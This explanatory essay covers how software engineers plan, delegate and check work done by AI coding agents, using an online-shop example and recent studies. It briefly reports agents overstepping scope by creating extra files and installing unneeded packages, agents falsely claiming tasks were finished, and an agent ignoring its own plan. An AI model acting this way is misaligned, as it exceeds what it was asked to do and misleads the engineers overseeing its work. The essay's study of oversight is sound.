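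Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers keep running it. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible". *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) applies the argument to coding agents. A language model doesn't change while a programmer works with it, so it can't learn the theory, and the programmer has to hold it. On this view, engineers have good reason to keep design decisions however capable the agent is.

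One could object that the compiler case shows only that documents failed one team. Other readers or better documents might have produced a better result. The case wasn't a controlled experiment, although Naur criticised advocates of programming methods for not running them.

Code can also preserve more knowledge than Naur suggests. Monperrus (2026) argues in *Knowledge as Code* that code stores knowledge in a form that a machine can check by running it. The shop could add a test that looks up where a customer lived on a given date. If someone later removed the old addresses, the test would fail, even if nobody remembered why the shop had kept them. Engineers would still have to decide whether an office belongs in the same table, which is the kind of judgement Naur had in mind.

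Agents may be able to make some of those judgements too. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, points out that agents' logs are full of guesses about how a system works and attempts to test them. When Goedecke races agents to find a fault, they sometimes win. The bigger problem, in Goedecke's view, is that agents have to rebuild their theory from scratch every time they start. Better memory could reduce that problem, so it gives people less reason to keep design work permanently than Naur's "strictly impossible" would.

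Naur's argument also doesn't support a neat division in which people design and agents write the code, because a theory in his sense includes the details. To have a theory of mechanics, one must know Newton's laws and also see how they apply to pendulums and planets. By the same reasoning, an engineer who chooses the architecture but never reads the code would hold only part of the theory.

Goedecke argues that every programmer's understanding leaves something out. People wrote good software for decades without knowing every detail of the operating system beneath it. Goedecke now understands the code in less detail than when writing it by hand, but still well enough to reject about 80% of what agents produce almost at once. About half of the rest passes a careful review. This is one person's account, but it shows how an engineer can hand over most of the coding and still control the design.

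### Understanding that comes from doing the work

If this explanation is right, people should understand work they did themselves better than work they accepted from AI. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Each participant wrote one short program by hand, produced another with a chat tool, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted small faults in all three programs, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign, and asked the participants to find them.

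On average, participants finished this search 20% faster and found 11% more faults in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated with the chat tool. The tool had saved them time on the programming, but they lost part of that saving when they came back to the code. People who relied heavily on the tool and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

Earlier results are mixed. According to Oertel and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin found that developers who learned an unfamiliar library with AI scored lower on a quiz afterwards. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference between people working with and without AI, but their study was smaller, with 21 participants.

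Many engineers worry about this effect, which they often call cognitive debt. It is the gap between what people understand about a system and what they need to understand to work on it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that even someone who writes messy code comes to partly understand it, whereas someone who accepts generated code may not. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 blog posts and similar sources, finds that the gap can grow unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests. Some members of the focus group kept work for a related reason. One said, "I fear that I will lose the skills myself."

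These studies and worries are mostly about code, though, and everything in Oertel's experiment fitted into a single short function. If engineers kept all work that helped them understand a system, they would keep much of the coding as well. This reason can explain why they keep design in particular only if design teaches them more per hour than coding does. That is plausible, because someone who spends an hour choosing the dated list of addresses will know why it exists, even if an agent writes all the code that uses it. But nobody has compared how well engineers extend a system when they chose its design and when they only approved an agent's choice.

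### How well agents design

In July 2025, many Microsoft developers thought AI was bad at design. They complained that it invented facts, relied on familiar patterns and lacked information about their systems. System design was among the tasks where they used AI least and felt the least need for it.

Research on agents' code partly supports engineers who keep design decisions. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, the share of tests that agents passed fell by 27 percentage points on average when a task added more rules about structure, such as which parts of a program may access the data. In another, more capable models tended to write more bloated code with more tangled connections between its parts, and detailed instructions didn't prevent this. However, Larsen and Moghaddam found no change in the number of architectural smells, which are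 warning signs of poor structure, after Java projects adopted agents. Agents can therefore struggle with structure on particular tasks without visibly damaging whole projects.

If poor performance is the main reason engineers keep design, they should hand over more of it as agents improve. In the Microsoft survey, developers with more experience of AI did accept more autonomy from it. They may have learned what AI can do, or people who were already willing to trust AI may have used it more.

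Choudhuri and colleagues expect developers to relax only some of their limits on AI use. Developers who hold back because tools are unreliable may change their minds, but those who think a person should make the decision may not. Some wanted limits even on tasks they thought AI could handle. However, people may eventually hand over work they say they never will, especially if they have not yet worked with an agent that does it well.

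Agents had improved a year later, but planning still came last in Wu and colleagues' survey.

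## Planning a task with an agent while keeping the design

Engineers who keep design decisions for themselves can still get a lot of help from an agent. It can read the code that a new feature will affect, suggest ways to build the feature and look for gaps in a plan. In what researchers call co-planning, an engineer and an agent work out a plan together before the agent writes any code. Many coding agents have a plan mode for this, in which they read files and propose a plan but change nothing until the engineer approves it.

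Developers seem to object less to this kind of help than to agents planning alone. In the 2025 survey by Huang and colleagues, using agents for high-level planning received 13 favourable mentions and 23 unfavourable ones. Brainstorming received 11 favourable and 5 unfavourable mentions, and planning a single feature received 6 favourable and 3 unfavourable.

### One feature, step by step

Suppose the online shop wants to let customers cancel their own orders, which they currently have to do by phone. The engineer could divide the work like this:

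| Step | What the engineer decides | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the goal, limits and success criteria | Customers can cancel a whole order until packing starts, and get exactly one full refund | Nothing yet |
| 2. Question the plan | What happens to a voucher the customer used | Reads the code and asks about vouchers, failed refunds and late clicks |
| 3. Settle the structure | How to store a cancellation, and where the rule about packing belongs | Suggests options and their drawbacks |
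| 4. Split the work | The pieces, their order and the test each must pass | Drafts the list and finds the files involved |
| 5. Release a few pieces at a time | Whether to accept a piece and start the next | Writes the code, choosing names and other details |

Some engineers already start with a short statement of this kind. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and analysed 102 Reddit threads about coding agents from May to August 2026. One of the 19 usually writes a plan that covers the situation, the success criteria and what the agent should watch out for. Some Reddit users also list what the agent must not do. One writes a "change contract" that names the files the agent may edit, the behaviour it should produce and what it must leave alone.

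The limits are worth writing down because agents often do more than an engineer wants. Eight of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed mentioned this problem, such as an agent creating extra files or installing packages nobody needed. At the shop, the engineer might rule out changes to the payment code.

In the second step, the agent looks for what the engineer forgot. One Reddit user describes a feature, tells the agent to "grill" them about it, and answers its questions until it runs out. Others have a model from a different company criticise the plan. At the shop, the agent might find that vouchers stop working once a customer has used them, and ask whether a cancellation should make them valid again. The answer isn't in the code, so the engineer asks the marketing team.

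*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents clarify a request before building. It gave nine models 100 incomplete requests for new software, based on freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. Agents could question a simulated client only before they began to build. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed every test on 67 of the 100 tasks. Models that understood the requirements better after the conversation also built better software (a correlation of 0.89), though stronger models may just be better at both. In the real conversations behind the tasks, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. Early questions therefore catch many missing requirements, but engineers will probably still need to reopen the plan later.

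Agents can also miss a gap entirely. One of the ten software practitioners interviewed in *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) had received a plan that could never have worked because it overlooked a network restriction described deep in another team's wiki. Engineers can reduce this risk by asking the agent to list the assumptions behind its plan, since a colleague may quickly recognise a false one.

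The third step contains most of the design. The agent might suggest deleting cancelled orders, marking them as cancelled, or keeping them and adding a separate record of who cancelled, when and why. The engineer chooses the separate record because staff cancel orders too, and the finance department has to match each refund to an order. The engineer also decides that the customer's account page and the staff tool will use the same function to check whether an order can still be cancelled.

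Before approving an agent's plan, engineers should ask about any part they can't explain. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* asks agents questions such as "why do you think we need two classes?" Another writes the central piece of code by hand when the agent keeps misunderstanding the task in its plans. A Reddit user gives the model a rough outline of the program in pseudocode to fill in, which limits what the agent builds and ensures that the user knows the design.

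The engineer can then split the feature into four pieces: the function that decides whether an order can be cancelled, the cancellation record and the return of items to stock, the refund, and the button on the account page. Each piece needs its own test. The first test could try to cancel an order at each stage from payment to delivery. The refund test could simulate a bank that doesn't respond and check that a second attempt doesn't pay the customer twice. Another Reddit user defines when a task is finished: "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes".

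In the last step, the engineer tells the agent to build only the first piece and checks it before letting the agent start the second. Suppose the agent then finds that some orders ship from two warehouses, which start packing at different times. The plan doesn't cover this, so the engineer should go back to the third step. If the agent carries on, it will have to decide for itself when such an order can no longer be cancelled.

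The plan should also record why the engineer chose this structure, so that an engineer who wonders two years later why cancellations have their own record can find the reason. Saved plans may often leave this out. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 GitHub projects in May 2026 and found 85 saved plans in ten of them. The plans mostly contained steps, file names and tests, and none was mainly about exploring design options. The sample is narrow, since 66 of the plans came from one project and the researchers searched only folders named after particular tools.

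### How experienced developers plan

Huang and colleagues saw developers working much this way between August and October 2025. Of the 11 who were building new features, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised an agent's draft, and one had an agent polish a plan written by hand. One of the two who revised a draft was building a login system, which was outside their field, and reviewed the agent's plan to make sure they could test each part.

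Another developer wanted to let users of a research prototype score annotations from 1 to 4. In the prompt, the developer explained how a user would give a score and where it would appear, and told the agent to ignore one panel for now. The developer then listed three steps: add a field to the data, respond to the number keys, and draw the score on the screen. The developer also named the existing function that should handle the keys. The prompt ended with "Please do just step 1 now." The developer had already decided how the feature would fit into the program and left the agent to write the code.

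The two longest plans that developers made with agents had 70 and 71 steps, but neither developer asked the agent to carry out more than six steps at once. Such long plans were unusual, since the median developer's longest plan or prompt had only four steps. Across all 13 developers, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt, though one developer averaged five and once requested 13. The researchers didn't test whether requesting fewer steps at a time led to better software, and today's models can probably handle more.

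Park and colleagues identified seven stages in how developers supervise an agent, starting with planning. Each of their 19 developers worked on a task of their own for about 40 minutes, then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. Developers plan the task, then either monitor the agent or wait, perhaps while they start another job. They review the result and, if something is wrong, either teach the agent through another prompt or fix the problem manually, then review the work again. If they spot a fundamental problem while the agent is working, they stop it and return to the plan. Some finally update assets, such as instruction files, so that the agent can avoid the same mistake next time.

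The researchers adapted these stages from Sheridan's older framework for supervising machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. In that framework, people first make a plan and then translate it into commands. A coding agent can act on a plan in ordinary language, so the two stages merge, and anything missing from the plan is also missing from the agent's instructions. One developer said that "the planning itself was the teaching". However, the developers had seen Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced the stages they chose.

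The Reddit threads suggest that developers are planning more so that they have less to supervise later. Users said that a detailed plan let them leave an agent alone for longer and correct it less often. One reported that if the plan for the architecture and tests was tight enough, the agent could do the whole job in a single pass. Nobody measured these benefits, and the researchers picked the threads with the most passages about supervision, so people who supervise very little are probably missing. In the first 30 threads they examined, the researchers marked 366 passages about review and 204 about planning, so planning clearly hadn't replaced checking.

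### Who decides in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 2025–26 covers far more people (about 235,000), but in less depth. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, classed each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the person or to Claude. Planning included decisions about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution included decisions about which files to change, what code to write, and which programming language and commands to use.

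On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the shop's new feature, "customers can cancel until packing starts" is a planning decision, and which file to put that rule in is an execution decision. A design choice that Claude makes without comment, such as how to store a cancellation, may count as execution, so people may have kept less of the design than the 70% suggests. The percentages also appear to weight every decision equally, although a few early choices can affect all the later ones.

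Claude typically took about ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command. It took about eight when people made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The difference may arise because close control means more frequent check-ins, but people may also hand over more of the planning on jobs that need many actions anyway. These actions are much smaller than the steps Huang and colleagues counted, since an agent may need a dozen of them to complete one step of a plan.

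Anthropic also had Claude rate how well each person seemed to understand the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's.

This gap is much smaller among similar sessions. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the person's occupation and the model, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more actions over the four steps from novice to expert, whereas without the adjustment the number of actions more than doubles.

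The study's strict measure counted a session as successful only if there was evidence such as passing tests. By that measure, after adjusting for the type of work, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and people rated intermediate or higher in 28–33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%. Most of the overall gain came between novice and intermediate, so an engineer may need only a working knowledge of a subject to direct an agent well in it.

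These results fit the idea that precise plans help, because precise directions were one of the signs of expertise. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a person may look more expert because the session went smoothly. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

The longer runs that experts set off are compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that experienced developers hand over only a little work at a time. An engineer who has settled how cancellations work can hand over just the refund and let the agent take 30 actions to build and test it. Models also improved between the two studies, which probably made longer runs safer.

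### When a vague plan gives the design away

An engineer can write a plan and still leave much of the design to the agent. One developer quoted in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* warned that with a high-level plan, "you get high level code". The developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write code for exactly that journey and not let the user set the length of the break, because the plan didn't mention it. A good design would include that option, which may seem obvious to an experienced programmer.

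The agent may also settle the same question differently in different places. Another developer in the study had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere, which produced a "hodgepodge". At the shop, the agent might let customers cancel an order on the account page until packing starts, while the staff's tool allows it only until someone prints a delivery label. Both checks work on most orders, but if the warehouse prints the label before it packs, customers can still cancel an order when staff can't.

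In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a small task-management system three times from a list of features, with no architecture to follow. Every version had all the required functions and a working demonstration. But each kept its data in a single shared store, and none had the separate messaging component that the researcher's architecture required. Their average quality score was 5.08 out of 10, compared with 8.42 for versions built from a description of that architecture. The gap exaggerates the harm of leaving out the description, because two of the four scores measured how well the code followed an architecture the agent had never seen. A shared store might have been a reasonable choice for such a small system. But the score for general code quality was also lower without the description, at 7.33 compared with 9.00.

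An agent may not follow even a clear design decision when it builds a feature. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers plan two features for a bookmark manager, one in an agent's ordinary plan mode and one in Waypoint, the researchers' own planning tool. Agents then built the features without further help. One feature had to hide deleted bookmarks throughout the program while keeping them recoverable. To avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one, a developer asked for a shared filtering component, and the agent put it in the plan. The agent created the component but used it in only one place and added separate filters across 34 files. The feature passed all the researchers' tests, but anyone changing the filtering rule later would have to find every copy.

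In the ordinary plan mode, agents carried out 11 of the 18 checkable commitments that developers had added to their plans. With Waypoint, which lists a plan's assumptions and attaches a check to each stage, they carried out 31 of 33. The two sets of requests differed, so this isn't a clean comparison. Planning made no difference to the behaviour that the tests covered, since every feature passed, including 16 that agents built with no plan.

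An engineer can approve a plan without understanding it. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later. Developers who used Waypoint felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan.

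Several signs suggest that an agent is making design choices the engineer meant to keep:

- The diff includes files or packages that the plan doesn't mention.
- Two parts of the program answer the same question in different ways, like the two checks on whether an order can be cancelled.
- The agent adds a special case each time it meets a new kind of order.
- The engineer can't explain why a component exists without asking the agent.

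A Reddit user quoted by Park and colleagues described "scope drift over long sessions", in which each fix builds on the agent's earlier assumptions. Another small correction may then only make the problem worse. The engineer should go back to the plan, settle the open question and have the agent redo the affected part.

Repeating the plan during the work takes the engineer almost no effort and may prevent some of this drift. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 attempts by agents to fix bugs in existing software. Agents followed a standard four-stage plan more closely, and fixed more bugs, when they were reminded of it every five steps. They did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. These results may not apply to designing a feature, because the models were older or smaller than today's best and the plan was a general routine for fixing bugs.

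### When specifying costs more than doing

Planning takes time, and developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said they couldn't always tell how much guidance an agent would need for a task, or when the effort of guiding it would outweigh the benefit of using it.

Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends planning when the approach is uncertain, the change affects several files or the code is unfamiliar. It suggests skipping the plan if "you could describe the diff in one sentence." Renaming a variable meets that condition. A request to let customers cancel orders may be one sentence long, but the diff would take more than that to describe because it would include the cancellation record, the refund and the return of items to stock.

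The inequality for handing over a task gives a rough way to decide how much planning is worthwhile. In the study by Felder and colleagues, reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 in the ordinary plan mode. Ten extra minutes of planning would add ten minutes to S, the time spent specifying the task, so they are worthwhile only if they save more than ten minutes on checking, repairs and unnoticed errors.

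In the earlier postage test example, repairs and unnoticed errors added only 5.4 minutes on average, and checking took another five. Planning would save barely ten minutes even if it removed all of this, so it isn't worth doing. For the data model, each unnoticed error added 600 minutes. Ten minutes of planning would save more time than it took if it cut the chance of such an error by just two percentage points, from 20% to 18%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it makes sense to plan hard-to-reverse choices carefully even when the code is short.

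If a plan names the function, writes out each condition and explains every exception, the agent has little left to do except type. Some of the Reddit users make "surgical edits" by hand when a change would take longer to describe than to make. Repeated corrections are another sign that it may be quicker to write the code by hand. Anthropic advises people who have corrected Claude more than twice on the same issue to start a fresh session with a more specific prompt, but that takes longer than writing the code if the prompt has to spell the code out.

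When nobody yet knows what a feature should do, the engineer can't write a precise plan. A deliberately loose request can still be useful, as long as everyone treats the result as disposable. The agent could build a rough cancellation page in an afternoon, and the customer-service team could try it with made-up orders. They might point out that most callers want to change an order's delivery address rather than cancel it. The engineer can then throw the prototype away and plan a way to change addresses instead.

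## How engineers check an agent's output

Most engineers combine several checks on an agent's output. In the survey by Wu and colleagues from August and September 2026, 63% compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 53% tried to understand the approach behind a change. Only 38% relied on automated tests, 21% on another developer and 12% on another AI tool.

Scientists who write code for their research check less formally. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts from July and August 2025, each describing a single task done with an AI tool. About 53% of the accounts described running the code, while 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. The researchers counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the writer clearly meant automated tests, so the 3% may be a little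 low. People's confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the checks they described.

### Five checks on one search filter

Suppose the online shop's search page lists every matching product, including those that have sold out. An engineer asks an agent to add a box labelled "In stock only", and the agent changes about 150 lines in five files. The engineer could check the work in five ways, ordered here from quickest to slowest. The times are invented, but plausible for a change of this size.

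The engineer can **run it and look**, which takes about two minutes. Searching for "jacket" and ticking the filter's box shows whether the box works at all and whether it covers the search button on a phone. Missing products are harder to notice. If a jacket has sold out in medium but not in large, the filter might hide it, and the engineer would notice only if they were looking for that jacket. This check suits work with a visible result, such as web pages and charts.

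For work such as adding pages to a web application, experienced developers can check much of an agent's output by looking at the running application. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers doing this work on an unfamiliar application in March 2026. The four who did well on both the tests and the follow-up interviews looked at the running application more than the others and spent only 1.5% of their time viewing code. They also ran the supplied tests and spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent work, so they didn't rely only on how the application looked.

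**Skimming the summary and the function signatures** takes another two or three minutes. A signature gives a function's name, inputs and output. The engineer might notice that the summary mentions a change to the checkout, which a search filter shouldn't need, or that a new function seems to duplicate one the basket already uses. Skimming suits long but predictable changes, such as renaming a function in forty files, and helps the engineer decide where to look more closely. But a signature doesn't show what happens inside the function, and the agent writes the summary itself. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

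**Running the shop's existing tests** takes a minute and shows whether the filter broke something that used to work. New tests might take ten minutes even if the agent writes them, because the engineer has to read them to know what they cover. One test could set up three jackets, one in stock, one sold out and one available only in large, then check that the filter hides only the sold-out one. Tests suit rules with a known right answer, especially for situations that are tedious to create by hand.

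A test is evidence for a change only if it would fail without that change. For example, if every jacket in the test data is in stock, a test of a search filter for in-stock items passes even if the filter does nothing. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025), the software engineer Simon Willison objects to people who send colleagues huge untested changes and leave the checking to code review. *Reasonable Doubt* (2026), a blog post about that essay, summarises the proof he thinks developers owe their colleagues: manual tests of normal and unusual cases, and automated tests that fail if someone reverts the change.

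**Reading the diff** might take fifteen minutes. The engineer could discover that the new code sends the warehouse's system a separate request for each product. That is quick in a test shop with 12 products, but a real search with 200 results would send 200 requests. The filter still shows the right products, so the engineer wouldn't find the problem by looking at the page or running the test above. Reading the diff suits most changes to code that other people will maintain, but it can miss a fault in the unchanged code that the new lines call.

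**Reading every line** could take an hour or more, because the engineer works out what each new line does and how it interacts with the existing code. They might find that the shop's stock count includes jackets on display in its high-street store, which nobody can order online. This method suits code that handles payments, passwords or personal data, but is probably excessive for a search filter.

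Slow checks don't replace quick ones. An engineer who has read every line may still not realise that a box covers the search button, which a glance at a phone would reveal. Passing tests doesn't show that the engineer understands the code. One developer Qiao and colleagues observed passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution, and admitted they hadn't really looked at any files.

### Four shortcuts

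Developers often have to review more code than they have time to read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers about this in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The researchers describe four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete; planning the task with the agent; watching it work; and reviewing the result. The interviewees rarely watched agents work, perhaps because they handed over small tasks that an agent often finished within a minute. They talked most about the final review, for which they relied on four shortcuts.

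Some engineers read and corrected the agent's plan, then assumed that the agent had followed it. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. Another had switched to writing detailed specifications because criticising each of the agent's steps was too slow. The plan is an unreliable record of the work because the agent writes it before the code and, as Felder and colleagues found, doesn't always follow it.

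Developers also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer always has the agent run an agreed set of tests and show the results, because bad results are easier to spot than bad code. Another thought that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as "a complete black box" and let the agent regenerate it whenever the requirements changed. Somebody would have to write tests for everything the product manager and the designer want. At the shop, nobody could have written tests for old customer addresses, because nobody yet knew the finance department would need them.

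The third shortcut was eyeballing, or looking quickly over the agent's output. Before sharing code, one developer looks at every function signature and asks the agent whether the ones that seem out of place are needed. Another has the agent draw a diagram of how data moves through a large pull request, then checks that the main parts are there and connect properly. A diagram can reveal a structure that is hard to see in a diff, but the agent that drew it also wrote the code, so the same misunderstanding may appear in both.

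Finally, developers deferred to the agent when working with unfamiliar languages or libraries. One usually had to trust the model's use of a library they didn't know. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This developer reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Line-by-line review takes the most effort of any check, but it can reveal little to an engineer who is new to the language. A third developer gives two agents the same prompt and has more confidence in the answer if they agree. Agreement is some evidence that the answer is right, though weaker than it seems if both models learned the same mistake from similar training data.

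Engineers can check an agent's work even when the task is unfamiliar. Three of the developers whom Huang and colleagues observed in 2025 had tasks outside their field and couldn't easily judge the agent's code. They didn't necessarily read it, but they closely followed the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour. Two refused to let the agent install some packages, and one tracked down faulty code with a debugger, a tool for pausing a running program and inspecting it. The nine who had an agent write code in their own field reviewed every change.

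### Are the shortcuts justified?

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these habits "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". Agents produce a lot of code, which takes developers longer to understand than code they wrote themselves. Each correction may alter several files, so the developer has to review the work again. The researchers draw on Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and information look for a good enough option because they can't find the best one.

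*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly commits grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. Even at 500 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines would take 30 hours.

People also read less of the code as agents become more reliable. Willison's golden rule was once not to commit production code unless he could explain exactly what it did. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, a critical blog post, contrasts this with his later admission that he no longer reviews every line, even for production. Willison (2026) called it a "disturbing realization" that careful work with agents and accepting their code unread had begun to converge in his own practice. *The End of Code Review* (2026) supports this change, arguing that agents can now meet every goal of code review and that people should concentrate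 on architecture with lasting consequences, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen.

Even necessary shortcuts can be unreliable. The interviews show why developers take these shortcuts but don't measure how many faults they miss. Dhanorkar and Passi disagreed at first about whether the habits were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. They resolved this by re-examining the developers' motives, which can't show whether the habits work. The paper doesn't establish which habits are worth keeping. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), participants failed to fix most of the hidden faults that had passed the supplied checks, yet were usually confident in their solutions.

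Several shortcuts can also fail for the same reason. Suppose nobody thinks of jackets that have sold out in only one size. The plan won't include them, tests written from the plan won't cover them, and the agent will report that it did everything in the plan. The engineer then has three reassuring results that share the same omission. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises a similar objection to letting one model approve another's code, because it is unclear what independent evidence remains. Ten minutes with someone from customer service, who knows what shoppers complain about, might be more useful than a fourth check based on the plan.

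Necessity is a convincing reason to choose carefully what to read, since nobody can study 15,000 lines a week, but it doesn't justify all four shortcuts equally. Relying on tests is the easiest to defend if a person has reviewed them, because that person knows what they cover. Deferring to the agent is the hardest to defend, because an engineer who does it will have trouble noticing the agent's mistakes.

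These interviews are also more than a year old. The developers worked at well-resourced companies and mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents can now complete longer tasks, which leave more to check at the end, and engineers may now have to watch the agent as it works.

### How checking divides the work

The need to check the result also affects what engineers ask for. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues split their work into pieces, and one wanted each piece to have few side effects and be testable on its own. A function that takes a list of products and returns the ones in stock fits this description, unlike a request to "help customers find what they want", because the engineer knows the input and the correct output. Since checking takes time, pieces that are quick to check are more often worth delegating. If engineers keep choosing such pieces, agents end up with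 work that has a visible result or a known right answer.

The sessions Huang and colleagues observed fit this pattern. Twelve of the 13 developers had an agent write code. Five of the 12 checked the code mainly through the program's interface, and five mainly from the command line, where they could run the program or its tests. Only two relied mainly on a diff. All the developers chose their own tasks, so they may have picked ones that were easy to check through the interface or command line.

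Checking pieces separately doesn't show whether they work together. Say the shop's engineer gives an agent three tasks: add the filter, show the number of results, and let customers save a search. Each piece passes its own tests. But the count might include sold-out products that the list leaves out, and a saved search might not record that the customer had ticked the box.

Tests can catch some of these faults too. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of the evidence that accompanies agents' pull requests, distinguishes between changes to the logic inside a module, which call for unit tests, and changes to an interface between modules, which call for integration tests. An integration test runs several parts together, so it could compare the number of results with the length of the list. But someone must first decide whether the number should include sold-out products. No single piece contains the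 answer, so the decision tends to stay with the person who divided up the work. Engineers who prefer to delegate checkable pieces can therefore end up keeping the design work without intending to.

One interviewee reported reading every line because colleagues had to make decisions about integrating the code with the rest of the system and relied on the developer to know exactly how it worked.

Ease of checking only partly determines which tasks developers hand to agents. Checking documentation for accuracy can take careful reading, yet developers readily hand over the writing of it, probably because mistakes in it usually do less damage. They also keep some easily checked tasks because they enjoy them or want to learn from them. And a task is often easy to check because an engineer has already made the difficult design decisions. For example, the filter function has a known right answer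 only once somebody has defined "in stock".

If checking limits what engineers delegate, making it easier could let them delegate more, even if the agents' code gets no better. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents present each piece of work in a form that suits it. An agent could show a picture of a web page so a person can judge the design at a glance. For a data-processing program, it could write a short summary of the main steps, including how the program handles missing values.

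### Prototypes and production code

The same kind of code can need very different amounts of checking. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* often builds prototypes for demonstrations and is happy to let the agent "run wild" if the design doesn't matter. Another said of serious software engineering, "I read every single line."

A quick check and a close review can both be right, depending on the code. A prototype has few connections to older code and can be thrown away, so running it and looking at the result is usually enough. New production code has to work with modules that people wrote years ago, often for reasons they didn't record. One developer sometimes reviewed an agent's additions to such code more strictly than a colleague's. At the shop, the engineer could show the marketing team a rough filter after trying it for two minutes, but should at least read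 the diff before customers use it.

Not all production code is checked this way. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a live healthcare platform that an operator with no formal software engineering training built with an agent. She couldn't have built it alone, and she couldn't realistically oversee it by reading all the code.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. The median time that pull requests spent in review grew more than fivefold between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, and the number merged without any review rose by 31%. Time in review may include waiting for a reviewer, and other things probably changed between the two periods, so these figures don't show that people read more carefully or that AI caused either increase. They do suggest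 that some teams have responded to review backlogs by merging changes without review.

### When a check is enough

*Beyond Code Generation* recommends matching the review to the risk. A high-risk change might need tests written by people as well as by agents, security checks, a review by whoever is responsible for the code, and a canary release, which gives the change to a small share of users first. A change to the documentation may need far less. For the five checks, the same principle suggests these rough limits:

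| Check | Usually enough when | A sign that it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Run it and look | The result is visible and the code is disposable | A colleague breaks it by using it slightly differently |
| Skim the summary and signatures | The change is predictable and easy to undo | The diff includes files that the summary leaves out |
| Run the tests | A person has reviewed the tests, and they fail without the change | A customer reports a fault while every test passes |
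| Read the diff | The engineer knows the surrounding code | Something breaks in a file that nobody edited |
| Read every line | The engineer can explain the code afterwards | The code surprises the engineer on an input they hadn't tried |

Several of these signs appear only after the change is in use, so before merging, the engineer can ask which fault would do the most damage and whether any check so far would have revealed it. One participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capitalization, as it was supposed to. The participant tested this, and the code failed.

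A high acceptance rate doesn't show that developers checked the code well. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and agents. Developers committed 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly all of the code, and 56% in sessions where they shared the writing. The researchers point out that the agents may have written better code in the sessions with the higher rate, or the developers may have looked at it less closely.

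*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in popular projects needed no more follow-up work per line than those written by people, possibly because developers gave agents well-specified tasks with clear limits, which are also the easiest to check. But projects reverted some agents' changes much more often than others'. Compared with the same baseline, the odds of a revert were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. The level of checking that is enough for one agent may therefore not be enough for another.

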